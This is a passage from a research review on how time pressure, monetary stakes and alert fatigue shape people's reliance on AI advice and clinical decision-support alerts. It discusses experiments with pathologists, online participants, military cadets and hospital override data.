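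Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compare this result with an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who showed people an AI's prediction at the start of the task. In that experiment, people with more time were better at moving away from incorrect predictions. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that both results come from anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one encounters. Because moving away from that answer takes time, hurried people stay near whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

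The suggestion also helps make sense of Hou and colleagues' claim that people with ample time after seeing an AI's advice are less likely to agree blindly. This should hold for people who start with the AI's answer, but those who have already answered may need the extra time to be persuaded.

The face-matching result seems to contradict this because Hua and colleagues limited only how long participants saw the faces. Participants answered first, and those who saw the faces more briefly changed their answers more often. They had a weak first answer and as much time as they wanted to reconsider it, while Cao's participants with a short final phase had little time to reconsider.

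*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared early and late advice directly. Online participants played doctors who used a list of logical rules to choose a medicine for each sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also named a symptom that supported its choice. Some participants saw this advice alongside each case, some saw it only after answering, and some got no advice.

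In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, and about half of them saw two timers. One counted down the whole session, and the other showed a recommended maximum of 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when that time ran out. Swaroop and colleagues defined over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong AI recommendations that participants' answers matched.

| Advice | Accuracy score (no timers → timers) | Seconds per puzzle (no timers → timers) | Over-reliance (no timers → timers) |
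|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | n/a |
| Before answering | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| After answering | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |

The timers raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% when the advice came first, a statistically significant increase, and raised it less when the advice came second. Some of the increase is probably coincidence, since hurried people make more mistakes and will sometimes pick the same bad medicine as the AI on their own. But there is no obvious reason coincidence would matter so much more when the advice came first.

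The same advice was also more helpful to people in a hurry. Seeing it first raised the accuracy score by 0.11 without timers and by 0.23 with them. Participants with timers copied more of the AI's mistakes but still benefited more, because they would have made so many mistakes of their own without the advice.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes and found a much smaller effect. Over-reliance on early advice was 51% without timers and 56% with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. People who had been through a timed block kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, similar to the habit that the New Mexico students kept. Because of this carryover, Swaroop and colleagues gave each person only one condition in the main experiment.

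Swaroop and colleagues also found that participants who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half, with or without timers. Standard personality questions did not predict over-reliance to a statistically significant degree. The researchers split participants into two equal groups by how much they over-relied, and only the group that over-relied less was more accurate than both the AI alone and people working without it.

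Some participants received a random mixture of early advice, late advice and no advice. In this group, when the timers were on, people prone to over-reliance scored 55% on hard puzzles if the advice came first and 70% if it came after their own answer. For the others, late advice mostly slowed them down without making them much more accurate. These comparisons are exploratory and involve small groups, but they suggest that the best time to show advice depends on whether the person is prone to over-reliance.

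### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Students and online volunteers may not behave like professionals. Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work with pathology samples, of whom 25 were pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. Participants estimated the proportion of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate shown, and half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. This routine task affects treatment because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

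The AI was a working model that made real mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The screen also showed which cells the AI had detected and some examples to explain its reasoning.

The AI reduced the pathologists' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The benefit looks larger under time pressure, as it did in the experiments with faces and aliens, but here the difference was not statistically significant.

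To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published test, is about 0.01 to 0.11. The effect is small in practice. A pathologist who first estimated 40% and then saw the AI's estimate of 60% would settle on about 49.6% without the countdown and 50.8% with it.

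Some of this difference may be random variation rather than reliance. The formula uses absolute values, so moving away from the advice also counts as reliance. If the pathologist ignores the AI but happens to say 35% the second time, the weight of advice is −0.25, but this measure gives 5 / (25 + 5), or about 0.17. Random variation between the two sessions therefore adds to the score, and people who have only ten seconds probably vary more.

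Rosbach and colleagues also ran a regression that keeps the direction of each change. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the pathologist's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. But hurried first estimates reflect a pathologist's judgment less precisely, which can make the regression overstate the AI's influence. A comparison group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much people's estimates change anyway.

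The experiment also measured how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one common form of genetic sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 judgments made with the AI's help, pathologists switched to the AI's side of this threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38, which gives the paper's 7% rate of automation bias.

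This rate covers all 560 judgments, including those in which the AI was right or the pathologist had been wrong to begin with. Bad advice could not have overturned a correct answer in those cases, so the rate at which pathologists gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong must be higher.

The count was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown, but this doesn't rule out an effect of time pressure. If we treat the judgments as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly plus or minus 4 percentage points, so the countdown could have raised the rate from 7% to 11%.

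Rosbach and colleagues think that time pressure made these mistakes worse, because the average error was 27.8 points in the 19 hurried cases and 19.4 in the others. But the errors varied so widely that the 8.4-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The data are insufficient to show whether time pressure makes such mistakes more frequent or whether it makes them more severe.

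Experience seems to matter more than the time limit. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the pathologists into four bands of experience, and each step up was associated with a reliance score 0.06 lower, about the same as the effect of the time limit. A pathologist with more than 15 years of experience would be expected to score about 0.12 lower than one with 5 to 10. Lower reliance can be good or bad, since experienced pathologists who rely less on the AI will also reject some of its correct advice.

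*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports another analysis of what appears to be the same experiment. Pathologists followed the AI more when it agreed with their own earlier mistakes, but the countdown weakened this tendency. Hurried pathologists seem to have followed the AI more in general and been less selective about when they did so.

The 7% rate is close to the 6% to 11% found in other medical fields by a review that Rosbach and colleagues cite. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical systems raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgment by 26%. These figures do not separate hurried clinicians from unhurried ones.

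### Overruling takes time

Checking advice often takes longer than accepting it. *Automated decision aids* measured part of this extra time in an experiment where participants had to detect conflicts between aircraft. When participants answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than they did on comparable cases without an aid. A deadline should therefore make it harder to overrule bad advice, even if people are just as suspicious of it.

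In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants chose uninhabited vehicles for missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds per decision instead of 25. Salatino and colleagues, who describe the same experiment, report that participants also caught fewer of the aid's errors under the shorter limit.

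Tatasciore and Loft hoped that a more transparent aid, which reveals more about the basis for its advice, would remove the harm from time pressure. Transparency helped people use the advice more accurately, but the harm remained. This makes sense if people need time to read an explanation and compare it with the facts. The explanations for the alien puzzles were unusually easy to check, since each named a symptom that the participant could look up in the rules, but hurried participants still copied more of the AI's mistakes.

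People who cannot check the advice have to go by how sure they feel. In the face-matching experiment, the photographs disappeared before the system's answer appeared. When participants had only guessed, they changed their answer to match the system on 30% of pairs if it was right and 33% if it was wrong. When they had answered "definitely", they switched on 6.7% of pairs, whether the system was right or wrong. Hua and colleagues conclude that lower confidence may lead to more reliance. A brief glimpse could therefore increase reliance by lowering confidence, though whether that helped would depend on the system's accuracy.

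The time that advice saves also depends on when it arrives. In the alien puzzles, the timers cut the average time per puzzle by 35 seconds when the advice came first and by 24 seconds when it came second. Late advice can't save people the work of reaching a first answer, because they have already done it. Once they have an answer, the quickest option is to keep it, which may be why Cao's participants followed the AI less when they had to finish quickly. The drone operators could save time by agreeing with the aid, so time pressure made them follow it more.

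Designers who want people to think for themselves often withhold the AI's advice until people have given their own answer. This takes time, which may be short in an emergency. Swaroop and colleagues found that under time pressure, early advice gave similar accuracy in less time. In the luggage experiments, late advice worked better, since time pressure did not harm performance when people inspected the X-ray first. The better order probably depends on how reliable the AI is and whether saving a few seconds matters more than avoiding an occasional mistake copied from the AI.

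### Countdowns and emergencies

Most of these machines were right far more often than a real alarm is. In the face-matching experiment, half of the pairs showed different people, and 12 of every 13 "different" verdicts were correct. If the same system checked passports at a border where one traveller in a thousand is an impostor, it would still be right 92.3% of the time, but only about 1% of its "different" verdicts would be correct. In Copenhagen, about 18% of the alerts were true. Volunteers' agreement with a machine that is nearly always right is therefore weak evidence of how a hurried officer or dispatcher treats one whose alarms are usually false.

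Time pressure in the laboratory also differs from time pressure in clinical work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually hurry because of the number of samples waiting, rather than a time limit on each one. A large caseload adds workload as well as time pressure. Laboratory experiments do not fully separate the two either, since Tatasciore and Loft's participants reported a higher workload when they had less time. A volunteer who runs out of time moves on to the next image, while a doctor may have to keep treating the same patient as the situation gets worse.

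Experiments with people trained for dangerous work provide limited evidence about urgency. Salatino and colleagues asked 36 Belgian military cadets and officers to play drone operators and decide whether to attack. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI's recommendation. They attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of those where it would kill enemies but might also harm civilians. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the time limit or the AI on these percentages.

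Participants could still have followed the AI every time without changing the overall percentage of attacks, if it recommended attacking in some scenarios and holding back in others. They reported feeling slightly less responsible for their decisions when the AI advised them (69 versus 75 on a scale from −100 to 100) and when they had only 4 seconds (71 versus 73).

Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and a limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions with a simulated AI that summarised the patient's information and recommended a treatment than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone brought no statistically significant improvement. Neither kind of help slowed their decisions.

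The experiment shows that trained clinicians can use AI advice when time is short. But all of them worked under a time limit, so it cannot show whether they would have used the advice more or less without one. Some liked having a recommendation to check their decision against, while others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them.

The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when the AI had all the information it would get. By then, many of the clinicians had already started to decide. A real resuscitation has no such fixed point, because the patient's condition and the available information keep changing. Early advice is based on less information, while later advice may come after the team has acted.

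## Experiments that raise the stakes

The deadline experiments mostly changed only how much time people had, so they show little about how the prospect of a bad outcome affects people. Other researchers have changed the stakes by paying people for correct answers, fining them for wrong ones or describing more serious consequences. Higher stakes did not consistently turn people away from AI. Payments led people to reject more wrong advice in some experiments and to accept more of it in others. The best evidence of avoidance comes from experiments in which people chose between a human expert and an algorithm before either gave advice.

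### Paying people for answers about films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked online participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that an AI would probably get wrong, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered incorrectly. Participants could decline any question.

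In three experiments with more than 800 people each, participants were randomly assigned to have access to the AI's advice or not, and to have money at stake or not. Those with money at stake gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost anything for declining to answer. Answering therefore made money on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right.

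| Experiment | Requests for advice, out of 6 (no stakes → stakes) | Correct with AI | Correct without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once | 5.44 → 4.93 | 10% → 17% | 28% → 33% | 1% → 2% |
| Reminder at every question | 5.27 → 4.53 | 11% → 16% | 28% → 27% | 2% → 8% |
| Reminder, and advice shown automatically | n/a | 7% → 14% | 27% → 27% | 1% → 7% |

With money at stake, people asked for advice 9% less often in the first experiment and 14% less often in the second. This is different from discounting advice they had already seen, because someone who never asks for advice cannot be misled by it, even if they would have believed it.

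The second experiment allows a rough split between the two, assuming that people who did not ask the AI were right 28% of the time, like those who had no AI. People who did ask would then have been right about 9% of the time when nothing was at stake. If the stakes had changed only how often people asked, overall accuracy would have risen from 11% to about 13%. It rose to 16%, so asking less often explains about half of the gain. It may explain more, because people who did not ask may have been the ones who knew the answer.

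The third experiment is better evidence of discounting because the advice appeared with every question, so nobody could avoid it by not asking. Accuracy still doubled when money was at stake. The stakes had no effect on accuracy among people without AI, so most of the gain probably came from people going against advice they had seen.

Even so, most people gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In the second experiment, participants with money at stake would have done better to decline every question. By calculation from the published averages, they lost an average of about 6 cents per question with the AI and about half a cent without it.

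Because the advice was nearly always wrong, people who followed less of it were likely to get more answers right. So these experiments cannot show whether higher stakes made people check the advice more carefully or just made them less willing to follow it. An experiment would need to include some good advice to distinguish between these explanations.

### Telling good advice from bad

Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 450 online participants reasoning puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer, and let them consult an AI assistant. The AI gave the correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting one on others. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether they were right.

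Among people who consulted the AI, these incentives raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3% and the acceptance of correct advice from 87.6% to 92.2%. More careful checking explains this better than a general aversion to AI, which would have lowered the acceptance of correct advice too. Participants with incentives also solved more puzzles without the AI (64.2% against 42.4%), which suggests that they were thinking harder in general.

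Money may not explain the whole effect, since the same people also got feedback. Someone who follows the AI and immediately learns that the answer was wrong has a reason to check next time, whether or not she is paid.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) found that a larger bonus also made people less likely to accept wrong advice in a maze-solving task. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They also warn that fear of a serious loss could change this calculation in ways that a maze task cannot show.

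Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite effect. In this experiment, 52 online participants diagnosed a bone disease in cartoon creatures from 40 X-rays, first alone and then with an AI that diagnosed 28 of them correctly. One group read that the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus, guaranteed in full at 75% accuracy. The other read that it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, guaranteed in full at 90% accuracy. When using the AI, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

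In Johnson's published estimates, each standard deviation of extra time at low stakes roughly tripled the odds that people would stick to a correct answer when the AI disagreed. At high stakes, the same extra time multiplied the odds by 3.09 × 0.32, or about 1, so it neither helped nor hurt. Johnson concludes that people at high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, which is a stronger claim than these estimates support. Both groups also gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so it is hard to know how much the frightening description raised the perceived stakes.

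The two results may differ because the reasoning puzzles were easier for people to check than the X-rays. Someone who thinks harder about a puzzle can often see why the tempting answer is wrong. Johnson suggests that the X-rays left people unsure of their own judgment, so they deferred to the AI when the pressure rose.

### Penalties, deadlines and explanations

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people get right only about 55% of the time unaided. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. Haduong and Smith picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

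Every participant worked under three payment rules. One paid a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. Another added an 80-cent penalty for each wrong answer. The third had no penalty but paid the bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. A third of the participants saw no explanation of the AI's verdict, a third saw highlights on the words that had influenced it, and a third read an explanation written by ChatGPT.

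Haduong and Smith measured how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first resisted wrong advice. The table compares each combination with the one that paired the plain bonus with the same kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Penalty: accepting correct advice | Penalty: resisting wrong advice | Time limit: accepting correct advice | Time limit: resisting wrong advice |
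|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Worse | Little change | Worse |
| Highlighted words | Better | No change | Worse | Worse |
| ChatGPT's explanation | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Only the penalty combined with highlighted words improved the use of advice, and the penalty mostly offset harm from the highlights themselves. Under the plain bonus, people who saw highlights accepted correct advice less often than people who saw no explanation, and the penalty only closed that gap. ChatGPT's explanations helped people on both measures under the plain bonus, but either kind of pressure removed the benefit.

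Haduong and Smith suspect that the penalty made people more sceptical of ChatGPT's rather generic explanations. That would explain why they accepted correct advice less often, but not why they accepted wrong advice more often. They seem to have become worse at telling correct advice from wrong. The changes under the penalty were small, at 5% to 8%, and the type of pressure did not significantly predict either measure in the regressions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

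The penalty did make people take more care. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but this had almost no effect on accuracy. Extra effort helps little when people cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, as with Johnson's X-rays.

### Choosing a human over a better algorithm

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm, even when the algorithm is known to do better. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested whether this aversion grows as the consequences become more serious in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. They asked 143 German students to imagine running a business and to choose whether a service would be carried out by a human expert who succeeds 60% of the time or an algorithm that succeeds 70% of the time. Students earned €4 for a success, regardless of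 which service it was.

Each student considered one of six services. Failure could have grave consequences in three of them (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal files) but not in the other three (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). In the grave scenarios, 49.3% of students chose the human expert, compared with 29.2% in the trivial ones (p = 0.014).

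The odds were the same for every service, but the services differed in more than gravity. Students may have preferred a human driver because self-driving cars were new, for example, while computers have produced weather forecasts for decades. The division into grave and trivial services is also rather loose, since students rated the gravity of choosing recipes at 7.87 out of 10, not far below the 8.68 they gave to criminal files.

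Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, fixed this problem by changing only the described consequences. They asked 150 students to choose between a management consultant and a computer program for advice on a company's decision, with success rates of 60% and 70% in both scenarios. The consultant was chosen by 17.3% of students when failure would barely reduce profits and 30.7% when it could destroy the company. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and its calculated 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 27 percentage points.

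The paper gives some emphasis to the 99 business students, among whom the share choosing the consultant rose from 11.5% to 36.2%. But the published counts imply that the share fell among the other 51 students, from 7 of 23 (30%) to 6 of 28 (21%). The threat to a company may have meant more to business students, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

In both experiments, the graver consequences were fictional, since every student could earn the same amount. Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub*, made the loss more real. They had 200 students do a tedious coding task, then paid half of them €5, with €3 at risk, and the other half €2, with a chance to gain €3. Everyone would end up with either €2 or €5, and the algorithm again offered the better odds. Of those facing a loss, 23% chose the human expert, compared with 9% of those hoping for a gain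 (p = 0.007). Bizer and colleagues had predicted the reverse. However, their experiment changed how the stakes felt rather than how large they were.

All three experiments come from one university laboratory, and other groups have obtained different results. Filiz and colleagues cite a study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova that varied the harm from an algorithm's mistake, such as wrongly denying someone a job or a loan, and found no effect on aversion to algorithms. Bizer and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who found that the prospect of gain or loss affected trust in advice from a human but not from a computer. Neither study exactly repeated the German experiments, so they are stronger evidence against a general rule than against those experiments' particular findings.

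These experiments also differ from an emergency. The students chose an adviser but never saw any advice, and they could not rely on their own judgment, as a nurse usually does when she dismisses an alert.

### Blame, responsibility or checking

If people do rely less on AI advice when more is at stake, this may be because they check it more carefully and find more mistakes. They may also fear being blamed for trusting a machine, or want to keep responsibility for the decision themselves.

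Checking the advice best explains Shaw and Nave's results, but it cannot explain the German ones. The German students knew the odds and had no advice to check, and thinking more carefully should have made them favour the algorithm more. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, a scenario experiment, complicates this a little by reporting that people who understood statistics better were more likely to trust an algorithm when the stakes were low, but less likely when the stakes were high. This may be because they saw what an algorithm could miss about a person's life, but a correlation cannot establish that.

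A wish to keep responsibility does not explain the German results very well either, because the students had to hand over the decision anyway. Some may have felt more comfortable sharing it with a human. Haduong and Smith describe a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and led to poorer use of AI advice.

In the Belgian military experiment, Salatino and colleagues directly measured how responsible participants felt. Felt responsibility dropped slightly when an AI gave advice. It also dropped under the shorter time limit, most clearly in scenarios that set a military gain against harm to civilians (from 73.8 to 70.3 on their scale). Participants gave each rating after seeing a picture of a good or bad outcome, which may have influenced the rating.

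Salatino and colleagues had expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI, but they do not report how often participants followed its advice. The experiment therefore cannot show whether feeling less responsible was linked to following advice, or whether anyone rejected the AI's advice in order to stay responsible.

Fear of blame is the hardest explanation to assess, because these experiments gave participants little reason to expect any. A better test would be to tell half the participants that they must justify their decisions to a superior. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who were accountable for their accuracy relied less on automation and accepted fewer of its wrong recommendations. This suggests that accountability can make people check the advice they are given. It could also make them rely on the machine more. Johnson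 suggests that people may defer to an AI to share responsibility with it, and a clinician may fear legal liability for rejecting advice that proves correct.

### Small payments and imaginary patients

The sums were small. Nobody in the film experiments could win or lose more than 60 cents, though this was more than their basic pay of £0.30. Haduong and Smith guaranteed everyone at least $20 an hour. Such payments can test whether people try harder when accuracy matters a little more, but they cannot reproduce the fear of killing someone. Johnson's imaginary patients and Salatino's imaginary civilians cannot either, even for participants who take them seriously.

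How vivid the stakes are may matter as well as how large they are. In the film experiments, the same 10 cents had almost no effect on how often people with AI declined to answer when the researchers explained it once, but a clear effect when a reminder appeared at every question. The reminders may not explain the whole difference, because only the first experiment asked people how confident they were. A dispatcher would not need such reminders, because listening to a frightened caller already makes the stakes vivid.

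Payments also tend to treat all mistakes alike, whereas in an emergency one mistake is often far worse than another. Let p be the probability that an alert is true, M the harm from dismissing a true alert and F the harm from acting on a false one. Acting on the alert is better when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If missing a cardiac arrest and sending an unnecessary ambulance are equally bad, acting on an alert is justified only when the alert is more than 50% likely to be true. If missing the arrest is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. A dispatcher who fears for the patient may therefore be right to follow an alert that she thinks is probably false. If acting is the greater danger, as with a risky drug, the same concern is a reason to reject more alerts.

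## Hospital alerts about drug orders and worsening patients

When a doctor enters a prescription, software in many hospitals checks it against the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds a problem, such as an allergy or another drug that interacts badly with the new one. Other hospital systems, some trained on past patients' records, monitor vital signs and test results and warn staff when a patient is getting worse.

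Clinicians override most drug alerts, but the evidence that hurry causes this is mixed. Clinicians who see more patients do not clearly override more alerts, and doctors in one emergency department overrode fewer alerts for their most urgent patients. Hurry seems to matter most when responding to an alert requires work that the clinician has no time to do at that moment. Warnings about worsening patients can have the same problem, and some hospitals have dealt with it by sending the warnings to someone other than the doctor or nurse at the bedside.

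### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Two later reviews covered only interaction alerts, which warn that two drugs may be harmful together. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found an average override rate of 79.8%, while *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found an average of 90%. Neither average is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital, because the rates O'Sullivan and colleagues combined ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

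Studies also count overrides in different ways. Many count the clicks that dismiss an alert. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, studied an emergency department in Seoul where alerts appeared as a line of text beside the order and did not interrupt the doctor. They counted an override when the doctor completed the order without making the change the alert called for, so a doctor who lowered a dose for an unrelated reason would have counted as following the alert.

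In many of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors checked the charts afterward and judged whether each override was appropriate.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Most overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate. Doctors often wrote that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. For several types of alert, another common reason was "will monitor", meaning the doctor would give the drug and watch for problems. A doctor who does this has taken the warning into account, although the log records an override. But a doctor can also choose "will monitor" from a menu just to get past the alert, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found they could learn little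 about alert fatigue from such reasons.

The override rate and the share of appropriate overrides together give a more useful figure:

share of alerts wrongly overridden = override rate × (1 − share of overrides that were appropriate)

Among the studies in the review, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors in outpatient practices overrode 60.2% of interaction alerts and that only 12% of those overrides were appropriate, so the doctors wrongly overrode about 53% of all interaction alerts. Wong and colleagues found that intensive care staff overrode 91.9%, but 82% of those overrides were appropriate, so they wrongly overrode only about 17%. Comparing override rates alone would make the intensive care staff look much worse than the outpatient doctors.

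This does not show that intensive care makes people better at handling alerts. In another intensive care study, by Rehr and colleagues, staff overrode about 87% of interaction alerts, and the reviewers judged none of those overrides appropriate. Intensive care units are unlikely to differ so much in urgency. More likely, the two hospitals had different alerts or the reviewers used different standards. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but the criteria differed from study to study.

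Most overrides are reasonable, but inappropriate ones can harm patients. Five studies in the review looked for this harm, and all five reported an increase in adverse drug events.

Researchers often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, but few have measured it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a way to tell whether alert fatigue was present, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Ray and colleagues recommend establishing how often people respond appropriately to alerts, then looking for a large and lasting drop in that rate.

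Override rates may offer a rough way to recognise alert fatigue. Clinicians who are tired of alerts in general should override every type at a similar rate, while those who judge each alert should override some types much more than others. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports a pattern consistent with fatigue. In 2023, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts, including 98.5% of those about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of those about milder ones.

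Clinicians may have been right to override nearly all of the alerts, so even here fatigue may not fully explain the overrides. The alerts averaged 11 per patient, and a patient who tolerates a drug can keep triggering the same alert for as long as the allergy stays on the record.

### Workload and repetition

If being busy makes clinicians override alerts, busier clinicians should override more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders.

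Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders. But the acceptance rate fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. It also fell by 10% with every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that a clinician had already received for the same patient that year. These drops are relative, so a 30% drop from an acceptance rate of 20% leaves 14%.

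The results for drug alerts are less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate had little room to fall. Clinicians who received more repeated alerts accepted fewer drug alerts too, but the relationship was not statistically significant after adjusting for other factors.

The study is good evidence that volume of work was not the main problem, but poor evidence about hurry, because visits per year depend on how many hours a clinician works as well as how fast. A full-time doctor with 30-minute appointments can have more visits per year than a part-time doctor with 10-minute appointments. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that they had no information about time pressure.

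Limited time could partly explain the effect of extra reminders. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, and one who gets four accepts 14%. They accept nearly the same number per visit, 0.6 and 0.56. We would expect this if clinicians had time to act on only a fixed number of reminders per visit, but also if the extra reminders were not worth accepting. We cannot tell from the records which explanation is right.

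Repetition is also hard to interpret, because overriding can cause it. A reminder about a vaccine presumably stops once the patient has had the vaccine, so clinicians who dismiss more reminders will see more repeats. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of a reminder's later appearances if they had overridden it the first time, and 51.9% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Many clinicians may have simply stuck with their first decision. If so, repeated alerts waste their time, but overriding them does not show that clinicians have stopped paying attention.

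It is unclear whether alerts lose their effect simply because people get used to them. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, which are too few to settle the question. Acceptance clearly peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. However, Ancker and colleagues also cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

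Hospitals often respond to alert fatigue by removing unhelpful alerts. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, by Simpao and colleagues, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital removed irrelevant interaction alerts. The rate could have fallen this much even if pharmacists paid no more attention to the remaining alerts. For example, if pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will still override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. Removing those alerts would still save time.

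Having few alerts also doesn't guarantee that people will follow them. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, pumps that deliver drugs to newborn babies showed an alert at about 4% of infusion starts. Staff overrode 73.6% of these alerts, which is not far below the average for drug interaction alerts.

### Emergency departments and ward rounds

Comparing more urgent settings with less urgent ones tests the effect of hurry more directly than counting annual visits does. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched 18 clinicians on three cardiac wards in London and compared prescribing during ward rounds with prescribing at other times. Yoo and colleagues compared patients at different levels of urgency in their emergency department.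 Other studies compared departments. Poly and colleagues report one by Ahn and colleagues, and *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* examined 46,212 alerts in Saudi Arabia. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covered alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down some of these drugs slowly.

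| Alerts | Overridden in the more urgent setting | Overridden in the less urgent setting |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction alerts (Ahn and colleagues) | Emergency department: 94% | General wards: 57% |
| Antibiotic and blood clot alerts, London | Ward rounds: 80% | Other prescribing: 51% |
| Drug alerts, Seoul | Most urgent patients: 57% | Least urgent patients: 69% |
| Drug alerts, Saudi Arabia | Emergency room: 22% | Outpatient clinics: 29% |
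| Painkiller gene alerts | Emergency clinicians: 4% | Family and internal medicine: 52% |

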